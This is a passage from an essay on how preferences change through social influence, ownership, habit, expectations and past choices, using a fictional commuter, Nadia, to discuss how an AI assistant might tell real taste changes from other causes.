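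Other influences can last longer. In *Social Manipulation of Preference in the Human Brain* (2013), Izuma and Adolphs told participants how groups they strongly liked or disliked felt about various goods. Participants' preferences moved towards those of the liked group and away from those of the disliked one, and brain activity during the experiment was associated with preference changes several months later. Social influence on food ratings can also extend beyond the examples people see. In *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods* (2016), three days after seeing peers favour healthy food, people still rated unhealthy food lower than people who had seen no norm did (3.95 on average, against 4.60).

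The students who forgot the group's opinion within a week had seen hundreds of strangers' faces, with one number for each. Nadia has met the same colleagues every working day for months, so her preference could last much longer. Still, the three-day result is a reason not to assume a change is permanent just because it lasts until the next morning.

### Girard's theory of imitated desire

In *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel*, first published in French in 1961, the French literary critic René Girard made the much larger claim that, beyond basic needs such as hunger, people do not choose for themselves what to desire. They want what somebody else, whom Girard calls the model, wants or seems to want. Don Quixote longs for knightly glory because he imitates Amadis, the hero of his favourite romances. Amadis is fictional, so he can't compete with Don Quixote. But when the model is a neighbour, both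 people may end up wanting the same thing, and their rivalry makes it seem even more desirable. Girard also thought that people hide the imitation from themselves and insist that their desires are their own.

Before Girard, the sociologist Gabriel Tarde argued that beliefs and desires spread through imitation (cited in Kanwal and Tran, 2026, *Constructive Alignment*). Girard's version covers a kind of influence that approval and information leave out. A person may want a thing because of who wants it, without expecting to please that person or thinking they know better. The results with liked and disliked groups fit this well. Mauter and Liljeholm's results also suggest that copying can be a motive, or at least a mechanism, in its own right.

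But the experiments support only a modest version of the theory. Most of them find that a participant's existing rating or preference moves part of the way towards someone else's. They do not show that the original preference came from imitation. Participants in the Music Lab still responded to the songs themselves. Downloading a song also leaves it available to everyone else, so these experiments hardly test the claim about rivalry. The broad theory would be hard to refute anyway. If Nadia rejected what her colleagues wanted, Girard could say that she was imitating someone else, much as Stigler and Becker could always look for a hidden price. The theory does suggest that it would be useful for her assistant to ask whether one colleague she admires influences her more than the number who drive.

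### Whether conformity is just learning

An economist might reply that people who conform are just learning, and that their tastes stay the same. Others have often tried things we have not, so it makes sense to learn from their choices. Following a signal can be rational even when it is false. Participants in the song experiment did not know that the researchers had reversed the ranking, so following it is not evidence that they were irrational or that their tastes had changed.

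Paying people to be right helps test this reply. Someone who conforms for approval should conform less when errors cost money, whereas someone who conforms to be right may rely on others more, especially on hard tasks. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues with 90 participants in which payment roughly halved conformity on easy eyewitness tasks but increased it on difficult ones. In another experiment, 391 people answering trivia questions followed the most popular answer more often when paid for correct answers. These results suggest that people both learn from a group and try to please it, although other payment studies conflict and several were small.

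Learning about the options does not fully explain why people follow others. Mauter and Liljeholm showed participants exactly what each option had paid, so participants could learn nothing more about the result from the others' choices. They were still more likely to repeat a losing choice if both of the others had made it too than if neither had. If readers on the news site took earlier votes as evidence of quality, it is also unclear why they followed positive votes but corrected negative ones, unless they had reason to distrust the negative ones more.

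A defender of rational learning could extend the theory, as Moutoussis and colleagues do, to include people learning about their own tastes. That may well be right, but it gives up much of what made fixed preferences convenient for an AI system. If Nadia is still learning how much she values cycling, her choices are evidence of her current estimate, and her colleagues can change that estimate without telling her anything new about roads or cars.

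### When other people are part of the value

What other people want can affect a person's choice without changing anyone's tastes or beliefs, because it is part of what the person values. Such preferences are called interdependent. For example, people choose a restaurant because a friend loves it, or learn a game to play with their children. A person may also like something less as it becomes common, as happens with some fashions.

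Suppose Nadia values cycling to work at 6. She values driving at 5, plus 3 times the share of her colleagues who drive, because they give one another lifts and she enjoys the company. She prefers cycling by 6 to 5 if none of them drive, and driving by 8 to 6 if they all do. She switches to driving when more than a third of them drive, although the rule that describes what she wants has not changed. In Dietrich and List's terms, her fundamental preferences are the same, and driving with colleagues is a different outcome from driving alone.

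An assistant that tried to find out what Nadia "really" wants by removing her colleagues' influence would get the wrong answer here, because she benefits from their company and it would be odd to call that a distortion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that methods for learning rewards usually assume preferences are asocial as well as static. A reward function could include the number of colleagues who drive, but if the designer gives it only the labels "car" and "bicycle", it will record Nadia's switch as an increase in the value of cars.

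Approval is harder to classify, since being accepted at work may matter to Nadia too. It helps to ask whether she would be glad if the social pressure disappeared. She would probably be relieved to hear that nobody cares how she travels if she drives to avoid teasing, but if she drives for companionship, she would be sorry to lose it.

### What Nadia's assistant should look for

If an assistant recorded only that Nadia chose the car, it would infer that she now values driving more, wherever she is and whoever is with her. It might renew the lease, hire cars for her holidays and recommend flats with parking. If she drives for her colleagues' company or approval, the holiday cars would be a mistake from the start, and the lease could become one when she changes jobs. If she drives only because she thinks cycling is dangerous, the assistant would miss the chance to tell her about a safe route.

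Different explanations predict different behaviour:

| Why Nadia drives | When no colleague is there or will know | If she learns that cycling is safe | After she leaves the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks their driving shows that cycling is dangerous | She still drives | She cycles | She drives until she learns otherwise |
| She wants their approval | She cycles | She still drives to work | She cycles, unless her new colleagues also expect her to drive |
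| She enjoys travelling with them | She cycles | She still drives with them | She cycles, unless she finds new company |
| She values driving more for itself | She drives | She drives | She drives |

The assistant can learn what Nadia does without her colleagues from their holidays, a month at another office and her own weekend trips, without waiting for her to change jobs. It can also compare what she says privately with what she says in a group chat, though she may not think of a conversation with a workplace assistant as private. It should ask without mentioning how many of her colleagues drive, since an assistant that passes on such facts can become a source of social influence.

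No single check is enough. If Nadia keeps driving after her colleagues have gone, she is probably not doing it for their approval, but she may still have a mistaken belief about the road. If she also knows that the road is safe, her taste has probably changed, though that alone would not settle how much weight a preference formed this way deserves. It also would not show that her colleagues changed her taste, because by then she will have had the car for months, and owning and using it could have made her like driving more.

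## Preferences that follow ownership, exposure and habit

Habituation is a change in preference that comes from owning, using or repeatedly encountering something. It could explain why Nadia now chooses to drive. She may be reluctant to give up anything she already has, or she may have come to like driving as it grew familiar. Or she may be so used to a warm, dry commute that cycling feels worse than it did.

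### The endowment effect

In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler coined the term "endowment effect" for people's tendency to value a thing more when they own it. *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) demonstrated it with coffee mugs and large bars of Swiss chocolate. Students in one class each received a mug, filled in a short questionnaire and could then swap the mug for chocolate. Another class started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. Students in a third class started with neither and chose between the two.

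| What the students started with | Number of students | Ended with a mug | Ended with chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

Trading took almost no effort, since students only had to hold up a piece of paper. If ownership made no difference, about the same share of each class should have ended up with a mug.

These percentages don't show how strong the effect is. Ericson and Fuster (2013) point out in their review *The Endowment Effect* that a slight change in preference can reverse many choices if people were nearly indifferent to begin with. Prices are more informative. In another of Knetsch's tests, students who started with chocolate bars valued a bar at about $1.83 on average, while those who started with dollar bills valued one at about $0.90.

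Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, set up small markets to rule out other explanations. In the first, 44 students at Cornell University traded tokens that they could exchange for a stated amount of cash. They traded as often as economic theory predicted, which suggests that they understood the rules and didn't mind trading. The researchers then gave a mug to every other student. This split had nothing to do with who liked mugs, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been sold. Over four rounds, the students made only 20 per cent of the expected trades, compared with 41 per cent in a similar market for pens. The typical owner asked for more than twice what the typical buyer offered, and the gap did not shrink with practice.

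Buyers may have offered less simply because they were reluctant to spend their own money. To test this, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they preferred a mug or the cash. The median value of a mug was $7.12 for owners, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Owners and choosers faced the same choice, because both would leave with either a mug or the money. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to part with the mug.

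The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In the version that Ericson and Fuster set out, someone who owns a mug worth M to them will swap it for a pen worth P only if

P ≥ M × (1 + ηλ) / (1 + η)

η is how much the person cares about gains and losses in themselves, and λ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. If η is 1 and λ is 2, the mug's owner will trade only if the pen is worth at least one and a half times as much to them as the mug. Someone who values the mug at 6 and the pen at 8 would choose the pen if they owned neither, but would keep the mug if they already had it. M and P are the same in both cases, so a person can refuse a trade without liking what they own any more than before. People may also measure losses from what they expected to have rather than from what they own.

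### Liking things more over time

Some evidence suggests that ownership makes people reluctant to part with a thing before it makes them like it more. *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* (Loewenstein and Adler, 1995) describes an unpublished experiment in which people who had just received an object did not rank it higher among other objects. They became attached to it only when they had to consider exchanging it.

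People may come to like an object only after owning it for a while. *The Effect of Ownership History on the Valuation of Objects* (Strahilevitz and Loewenstein, 1998) reports four studies in which people valued an object more the longer they had owned it. They also came to find it more attractive, though not immediately. People who no longer had the object still valued it more than if they had never owned it. An assistant that took Nadia's car away for a week would therefore not restore the preferences she had before she got it.

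Ownership in those studies was brief, however, lasting 20 minutes in one and an hour in another, according to *The endowment effect with different possession times and types of items* (Colucci, Franco and Valori, 2024). To test longer periods, Colucci and colleagues asked 516 people online to imagine owning things for up to a month. People who imagined choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.86 on average. Those who imagined already owning it wanted $6.51 to part with it at once, $7.50 after a day, $6.52 after a week and $7.58 after a month. Imagined ownership clearly raised the value people put on the mug, but its length had no consistent effect. Because the ownership was only imagined, the study is weak evidence about how having a car for months would affect someone's preferences.

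### People do not see it coming

People are bad at predicting how attached they will become to something they own, which is a reason to distrust imagined ownership. Loewenstein and Adler showed students a mug and asked some of them to imagine owning it and predict how much money they would want for it. Everyone then received a mug and had a real chance to sell it. At Carnegie Mellon University, students who made predictions expected to want $3.73 on average, but minutes later they wanted $5.40. Classmates who had made no prediction wanted $6.46.

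The students had no incentive to predict accurately, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 106 people on executive courses. Some had a 50 per cent chance of winning a mug and had to name in advance the selling price that would apply if they won. They asked for $4.16 on average. This was almost the same as the $4.05 value given by people who did not have a mug and were choosing between one and cash. People who already had a mug asked for $5.96. Afterwards, 17 of the 34 winners said they would have liked to raise their price, and three wanted to lower it.

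If owners asked for more only because they were used to bargaining, they should have predicted their own prices reasonably well. Ericson and Fuster therefore consider this result better evidence of a change in taste than of a habit of buying low and selling high.

People may find it hard to learn from this mistake. Loewenstein and Adler suggest that people seldom have to give up something just after getting it, so they rarely notice their attachment to it. They may also forget what it was worth to them before. If Nadia says she always liked driving, she could be sincere but wrong. An assistant that had recorded and dated her earlier answers would have better evidence than her memory.

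### Is the endowment effect real?

The most serious challenge came from Charles Plott and the legal scholar Kathryn Zeiler. Plott had earlier proposed that people discover their tastes through experience. In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) argued that buying and selling prices might differ because participants misunderstood the experiment. They gave participants anonymity and, in most sessions, paid practice with the pricing method. Across three experiments with 74 people in total, owners no longer asked for more than buyers offered.

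In 2007, Plott and Zeiler found that people's reluctance to swap one good for another could also largely disappear. Participants in the earlier experiments may have assumed that the researchers had given them the better item, or felt it would be rude to return a present. When Plott and Zeiler made clear that chance had decided who got what, stopped emphasising ownership and let people choose on a form instead of by a show of hands, participants were much more willing to trade.

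Other researchers have had trouble confirming this account. Ericson and Fuster describe a study by Isoni and colleagues that randomly assigned people to either the old or the new procedures. It found no significant gap for mugs under either, so better training could not explain the gap's absence. A gap for lottery tickets remained even during paid practice. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, also failed to replicate the 2005 result. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied to Isoni and colleagues that the right procedures could turn the gap for ordinary goods "on and off".

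Legal ownership may not be what matters most. In an experiment by Knetsch and Wong that Ericson and Fuster discuss, people were very reluctant to exchange an item they were holding, even though the researchers had told them they did not yet own it. This is relevant to Nadia, who leases her car. But the researchers had not told these people that the items were assigned by chance, so some may have thought they were holding the better one.

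The economist John List questioned whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. At sports-card shows, he found that inexperienced collectors were reluctant to trade, while dealers and the most experienced collectors were not. The same was true when the goods were mugs and chocolate. This may be because people who dislike losses avoid becoming traders, so List later recruited 60 people and paid a random half to trade more over six months. In his tests, the share of the paid group who accepted a trade rose from 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, while the share in the other group stayed below 25 per cent. However, because List had paid them to trade, some may have accepted trades in the tests to please him.

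Practice at trading can apparently reduce the endowment effect, but Nadia is unlikely to trade cars often enough to benefit. Dealers may also think of their goods differently. Kahneman and colleagues had predicted no endowment effect for things people buy only to resell, and few people think of the car they drive every day that way.

More recent work has largely supported the effect but cast doubt on its explanation. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023) reports surveys of 4,000 American adults, who made real choices about lotteries. Owners again asked for more than buyers offered, but the gap was largely unrelated to how averse people were to losses in risky bets. Selling prices were at best weakly correlated with buying prices. An assistant therefore can't work out what Nadia would have paid for her car by taking a fixed percentage off the lowest price she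 would accept for it.

Overall, the evidence suggests that people often value things more when they have them, but that the size of the effect depends heavily on the experimental procedure. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from loss aversion. An assistant should expect the effect without assuming that it explains every refusal to trade.

### Familiarity and acquired tastes

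People can also come to like things they do not own more after encountering them repeatedly, a tendency the psychologist Robert Zajonc named the mere-exposure effect in 1968. *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)* (Chapman and Gneezy, 2024) gives the example of art and music, where people tend to prefer what is familiar. Nadia could have become fonder of cars just by seeing the same ones outside her office every day, even if she paid no attention to who drove them.

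Repetition doesn't always increase liking, because people also get bored. Loewenstein and Adler observe that one person may learn to love classical music by hearing it often, while another comes to detest it. If a system kept offering the same thing because the user had come to like it more, it could easily go past the point where more exposure helps. It would do better to keep checking whether the user's liking is still rising than to assume that everyone tires of everything after the same number of repetitions.

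Chapman and Gneezy describe two other ways in which repetition can change a taste. People may stop noticing an unpleasant feature, as they do with a strong smell after a few minutes. They may also come to associate a thing with its effects. For example, coffee may taste better once they connect its bitterness with the lift from caffeine. Either process can produce an acquired taste, a liking that develops with repeated experience and often replaces an initial dislike.

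Acquiring a taste differs from discovering one that was already there. Someone who enjoys sushi at the first bite has probably discovered a taste, which takes only one try. Someone who forces down coffee for months before enjoying it has probably acquired one. The difference is less clear when enjoyment depends on skill. A beginner may find skiing frightening and enjoy it only after learning to do it well. Chapman and Gneezy count this as discovery, though the skier, like the coffee drinker, needed many tries.

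A person who takes up an activity as a means to something else can also easily seem to have acquired a taste for it. For example, someone may drink coffee only for the caffeine or the company. Chapman and Gneezy suggest imagining a magic button that delivers the result of an activity without the activity. A person who would press it was doing the activity for the result. Someone who likes the taste of coffee should be happy to drink good decaffeinated coffee alone.

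For Nadia, the button would put her at her desk at nine, dry and rested. If she would rather drive, she probably enjoys driving itself. If she would press the button, she values the car for its results, and a comfortable bus might serve her just as well. Her answer would be more useful if the assistant had asked the same question when she cycled. If she wouldn't have pressed the button then but would now, she used to enjoy the trip and no longer does, even though she says she prefers driving.

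### Habits that outlast their cause

A person can keep doing something without having come to like it. Chapman and Gneezy define a habit as behaviour that starts because of an incentive and continues after the incentive ends. For example, someone who joins a gym because membership is free may keep going once they have to pay.

Psychologists and economists define habit differently. In psychology, a habit is a learned link between a situation and an action. A student who cycles home after class every day may set off for home automatically on an evening when she has planned to eat out. An observer could learn almost nothing from this about what she wants that evening. In economics, a habit is behaviour that becomes easier or more worthwhile because the person has done it before. A regular gym visitor knows where to park and when the pool is quiet, so each visit takes less effort, even if swimming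 is no more enjoyable.

Chapman and Gneezy acknowledge that behaviour that depends on an incentive often stops soon after the incentive ends. They also leave open whether an outside reward can change the taste of someone who doesn't want to change. If Nadia kept driving after her employer stopped paying for the car, the payment could not be the reason she still drives, but this would not show that she enjoys driving.

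### The habit-stock model

Economists often represent habits with a habit stock, a number that past consumption builds up and that fades with time. In a simple version, satisfaction depends on how far present consumption exceeds the stock:

satisfaction = u(c − h)

next month's h = (1 − d) × h + b × c

Here c is what the person consumes this month and h is the habit stock. Each month a share d of the stock fades, and each unit of consumption adds b to it. The function u rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit matters most to someone who is consuming little more than they are used to.

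Suppose that cycling gives Nadia 12 units of comfort a month and driving gives her 16. Each month her habit stock falls by half and then grows by a quarter of that month's comfort, so it settles at 6 if she always cycles and at 8 if she always drives. Let her satisfaction be 100 − 120 / (c − h), where c is the month's comfort and h is her habit stock, and suppose that paying for the car lowers it by 10 points.

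| | Satisfaction from cycling | Satisfaction from driving at her own expense |
|---|---|---|
| Used to cycling (h = 6) | 100 − 120/6 = **80** | 100 − 120/10 − 10 = **78** |
| Used to driving (h = 8) | 100 − 120/4 = **70** | 100 − 120/8 − 10 = **75** |

Nadia would not have paid for the car when she was used to cycling. But if her employer had paid at first, driving would have scored 88 in the first month, so she would have taken the car. Once she was used to driving, she would have kept it even at her own expense, because paying for it would have gone from 2 points worse than the alternative to 5 points better.

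But she is less satisfied than when she cycled, scoring 75 instead of 80. If she went back to cycling, she would score 70, 76 and about 78 in the first three months, then approach 80 as her driving habit faded. By the end of the fourth month, her total would be higher than if she had kept driving. An assistant that looked only at the first month would conclude that she was right to keep the car.

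The numbers are invented, and real habits may fade more slowly or not at all. The example also depends on the curve of u. If satisfaction rose by the same amount with every extra unit, the habit would reduce her satisfaction from both options equally and would not affect her choice.

### Becker and Murphy's constant taste

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy used a similar idea to explain addiction. In their theory, as Chapman and Gneezy describe it, satisfaction depends partly on a stock of past behaviour, and under some conditions a larger stock makes further consumption more valuable. A smoker's craving grows because the stock grows, while the rule that turns cigarettes and past smoking into satisfaction stays the same. Becker and Murphy would say that Nadia's deeper taste never changed, because both rows of the table above use the same formula and differ only in h.

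This makes habits easier to predict. A system with a fixed reward function could include h, estimate how fast it fades and predict that Nadia's choices would change if she stopped driving for a while. The same reasoning suggests a way to break a habit. Chapman and Gneezy mention paying smokers to stop temporarily, in the hope that they won't start again once the stock is lower.

Becker and Murphy's theory also treats addiction as rational, which requires people to consider how consuming something now will affect what they want later. Loewenstein and Adler agree that forming habits isn't irrational if people can predict the effect without bias. A person might refuse crack, for instance, because they foresee the addiction. But people who can't predict how they will feel about a mug in a few minutes are unlikely to predict accurately how they will feel about a car in a year. The habit-stock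 formula may describe Nadia's behaviour well even if she never chose to acquire the habit.

### What an owner's refusal to trade shows

Knetsch's results show how far wrong a system could go by ignoring who owned what. If a developer trained a reward model on the choices of students who started with mugs, the standard comparison rule would put the mug's reward above the chocolate's by log(89/11), or about 2.1. A model trained on the choices of students who started with chocolate would put the chocolate ahead by 2.2, and one trained on the choices of those who owned neither would put the mug ahead by only 0.2. Each model would predict its own group's choices well but could be badly wrong about the other groups.

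The assistant could make the same mistake with Nadia. If she refuses $400 a month to give up her car, it might infer that a car is worth more than $400 a month to her wherever she is. It might then book expensive hire cars for her holidays, although she would never have paid $400 a month to get a car.

Nadia may also have good practical reasons to refuse. Ericson and Fuster note that owners learn to use what they have and make other plans around it, as when a homeowner takes a job nearby. If Nadia has since enrolled her daughter in a school she can reach only by car, giving up the car would be a real loss. The assistant should ask about such plans before treating her refusal as an effect of ownership.

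The best time to ask what something is worth to a person is before they have it. If the assistant had asked Nadia to choose between the car and various sums of money before her employer's offer, it could compare those answers with her answers now. A difference would not prove that having the car caused the change, since her colleagues and the cancelled cycle path could have influenced her too. Without an earlier record, the assistant can describe next year's lease as a new choice between a car and a sum of money, neither of which she has yet. This is closer to the choosers' position, although she will still be used to driving.

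The assistant can also change the default. At one renewal the lease might continue unless she cancels it, and at the next it might end unless she renews it. If she accepts the default both times, she probably has no strong preference for either option, or she may not have paid attention. With the loss-aversion values used earlier, if she keeps whichever option she has, neither is worth more than one and a half times the other to her. If she renews the lease even when she has to act to do so, inertia is a less likely explanation. The assistant could try this with hypothetical questions first, because she would have no car if a real lease lapsed by accident.

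A trial without the car could reveal more, if Nadia agrees to it and has a safe way to cycle. If she hardly misses the car from the first day, she was probably just reluctant to give it up. If she misses it badly at first but less each month, habit is the more likely cause. If she still wants it back after several months, she may have acquired a lasting taste for driving, although having had the car could still make her value it more. The trial can also make cycling a habit, so the assistant should not treat what she wants at the end as her original preference.

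Nadia doesn't expect a cycle path to be built on her usual journey to work, and she may also have come to prefer driving partly because she thinks she will have to drive anyway. A trial on a safe route would leave out this possible influence.

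## Preferences that follow expected outcomes and past choices

Nadia may have come to like driving because she expects to have to do it, or because she chose it when she accepted her employer's car. Either would be a motivated taste change, one that makes a person more content with an outcome they expect or a choice they have made. The best-known example is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to discuss preferences that narrow to match a person's options. In the opposite change, which psychologists call a "sweet lemon", a person comes to like something unwelcome because it will happen anyway.

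### Wanting what seems likely

People often rate the outcomes they want as likely, but this could just be wishful thinking. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether expecting an outcome makes people want it. In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, they surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in California. Each questionnaire quoted one of five forecasts from an invented group of experts, ranging from a win for Al Gore by 51 to 43 per cent to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, on a scale from 1 to 9.

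When the forecast showed Bush losing, Republicans liked him less and Gore more. Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell, but the small rise in their ratings of Bush could have been chance. The 88 independent or undecided people showed no clear change. Few partisans can have changed sides, since party still affected the ratings far more than the forecast did.

A forecast of votes also tells people what others want, so social influence could explain this result. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment about an outcome that university officials would decide. They told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a large or small rise or cut in tuition fees. Students found a large cut less desirable when it was unlikely, and a large rise less objectionable when it was likely. The likelihood of small changes made no difference, which suggests that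 people adjust in this way only when they care about the outcome.

Each student gave only one rating, so the researchers compared different students and never observed anyone change their mind. The ratings also can't show whether the students' tastes changed or only their beliefs. For example, a student who hears that a large fee rise is likely may suppose the university badly needs the money.

### When the outcome arrives

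In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin studied what happens when something people already expect takes effect. In one of her three field studies, she surveyed 29 people in San Francisco just before a ban on plastic water bottles began and 50 others the week after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The second group viewed the ban more favorably.

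In Ontario, she asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would soon ban it. She asked again either two days before the law took effect (127 people) or two days after (121 people). The first group gave much the same estimates both times, but the second group said they had smoked less in those places than they had originally reported. The second group seem to have adjusted their memories so that the law felt like less of a loss, which is different from coming to like it.

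In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after his inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had wanted another candidate and of people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. Laurin had registered her analysis in advance, so she could not have picked the most favourable one later. But everyone got the new president on the same day, so she had no comparison group, and surveys from the first three days can't show how long the improvement lasted.

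People sometimes resign themselves to a restriction, and sometimes value a freedom more because someone is taking it away. Their reaction seems to depend on how final the decision is. In two experiments, people who heard that a restriction would certainly take effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did and cared less about the freedom they were losing. Others, who heard that the same restriction had a small chance of not taking effect, viewed it less favourably. Nadia might therefore have wanted the cycle path more than ever while the city was still debating it, and begun to lose interest once the decision was final. Her assistant can check this if it has dated records of what she said in those months.

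### Sour grapes as a mistaken forecast

A person who no longer wants something they can't have may still enjoy it if they get it. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six experiments on this by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants in Norway and the United States. In most of them, people took a practice version of a cognitive test and received false results, which placed half of them in the bottom 20 per cent and half in the top 20 per cent (*Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, Scientific American). Everyone then predicted how happy they would feel if they came in the top 10 per cent on the real test.

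Those who thought they had done badly predicted less happiness and said that the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. When the researchers then gave them a top score on the real test, they were just as happy as the people who had thought they were good at it all along. People with a strong drive to achieve were the main exception, because they correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

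Failure seems to have changed people's beliefs about their future feelings rather than their tastes. If their tastes had changed, success should have pleased them less. This is not quite conclusive, because a pleasant surprise can add to happiness and may have hidden a real loss of interest. The participants had also believed only briefly that they were bad at the test, whereas someone who has thought for years that a goal was out of reach may really have stopped caring about it.

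The result makes it less useful for the assistant to ask Nadia how pleased she would be if the city built the path after all, because she may underestimate her pleasure even if she answers sincerely. Her reaction to a few rides on a similar path elsewhere would be better evidence.

### Expectations as a reference point

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that expectations affect choices in a simpler way, which does not require people to talk themselves into anything. In their theory, loss aversion applies to whatever people recently expected to have. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, sets out the theory. For each good,

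satisfaction = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

where c is what the person gets, r is what they expected to get, and m is the ordinary value of each. The function μ multiplies a gain by η and a loss by ηλ, with η and λ as in the earlier formula for loss aversion. The person adds up the results for all the goods, so giving up an expected mug for a pen counts as one loss and one gain.

The person in the earlier example values a mug at 6 and a pen at 8, with η = 1 and λ = 2.

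| | Leaves with the mug | Leaves with the pen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the mug | **6** | 8 + 8 − 12 = **4** |
| Expected the pen | 6 + 6 − 16 = **−4** | **8** |

Someone who expects to leave with the mug will keep it, and someone who expects to leave with the pen will take the pen, even though the mug is worth 6 and the pen 8 in both cases. Kőszegi and Rabin use the term "personal equilibrium" for a plan that a person will want to carry out once they expect to do so. They add that people who can form any such plan should form the best one, which here is to take the pen.

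Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, tested the idea by giving people an item and varying their chance of being allowed to trade it. People with a lower chance were more likely to want to keep the item, as the theory predicts. But Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, varied only how likely people were to end up with a mug or a pen, and found no sign that expectations alone made people want to keep either. Their later version, *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), reports that simply assigning a good to someone could affect their choice, but that expectations did not play a large part. In *Randomizing Endowments* (2019), experiments with 930 people gave the theory only tentative support.

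Heffetz suspected that some experiments had told people the odds without making those odds feel real. In two new experiments with 480 people in total, he added repeated physical and visual demonstrations of the probabilities, and people's choices between goods moved in the direction the theory predicts. Two further experiments, with 127 and 120 people, used similar demonstrations to test whether expected pay affects how hard people work, but the demonstrations did not bring those results closer to the theory's predictions.

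Laboratory participants often have about five minutes to get used to an expectation, whereas Nadia has had months, so the weak laboratory results are not much evidence that expectations haven't affected her. The theory also implies that her feelings would take time to change back. If the city revived the path tomorrow, she would believe the news at once but might still feel for some time that giving up the car was a loss.

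### Brehm's experiment and its flaw

People mostly could not control the outcomes discussed so far, but Nadia had a choice about the car, and psychologists have long believed that choosing something makes people like it more. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate several products, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. In the second ratings, people typically favored the chosen product over the rejected one by more than before. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with what they believe or want. A person who has turned down a good radio feels better if they decide it was not so good.

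*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) explains an objection by Keith Chen and Jane Risen, who showed that the design can produce this result even when nobody's tastes have changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives further information about what a person liked from the start. Brehm also dropped the 21 per cent of participants who chose the product they had rated lower, reasoning that they had no stable preference for the choice to influence.

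Suppose eight people each hastily rate a toaster one point above a radio. Six actually prefer the toaster by two points, and two prefer the radio by two points. Each person chooses the product they prefer, then rates both again, this time accurately.

| | Toaster's lead in the first rating | Choice | Toaster's lead in the second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1 | Toaster | 2 |
| Two people | 1 | Radio | −2 |

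Following Brehm, the experimenter drops the two people who chose the radio. Among the other six, the toaster's lead has grown from one point to two. An identical control group rates the products twice without choosing, so nobody is dropped, and the toaster's average lead stays at (6 × 2 − 2 × 2) / 8 = 1. Choosing seems to have added a point, although nobody's taste has changed.

Keeping the two radio choosers would make the problem worse. The product they chose went from one point behind to two points ahead, a gain of three, so the average gain for all eight would be 1.5. The problem arises because the experimenter sorts people by their choices, which reveal differences that the first ratings missed.

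An assistant can make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose it estimated that Nadia liked two ways of commuting about equally, and after she chose the car, it estimated that she clearly preferred driving. Her taste may not have changed, since the first estimate may have been wrong. To find out whether choosing the car changed her taste, the assistant has to separate the effect of the choice from what the choice revealed about the taste she already had.

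### Choices that carry no information

One solution is to make people believe they have chosen something when they have not. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose blindly between two hidden holiday destinations and saw which one they had "chosen" only after pressing a key. The experimenters had assigned it at random, so it could not reflect an existing taste, but people still rated it more highly afterwards. A meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues (2021), which covered only experiments designed to avoid the flaw, also concluded that choosing changes preferences.

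Johansson and Hall showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed them the chosen photograph so that they could explain their choice. In some trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most people did not notice, and some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness. It also occurred with jam and tea at a supermarket, where customers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

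In a later version, people chose between the same pairs of faces a second time. They made the same choice 93 per cent of the time when the faces had not been swapped, but only 56 per cent when they had. As Johansson and colleagues point out, many people now preferred the face they had first turned down. The experimenters decided which pairs to swap, so an existing preference does not explain the difference. But people had also spent longer looking at the face they were handed, and had just given reasons for liking it. They may have chosen it the second time because it was familiar or to be consistent with those reasons.

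People's preferences can also depend on the effort they make and whether it succeeds. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2019), in *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, asked people to repeatedly rate foods and decide whether to make a physical effort to get each one. Statistical models in which past actions changed the values people placed on the foods explained the data better than models in which those values stayed fixed. People came to like the foods they had decided to pursue, and liked them even more if they had succeeded in getting them. These changes also affected their later decisions about effort, so they weren't limited to the ratings people gave.

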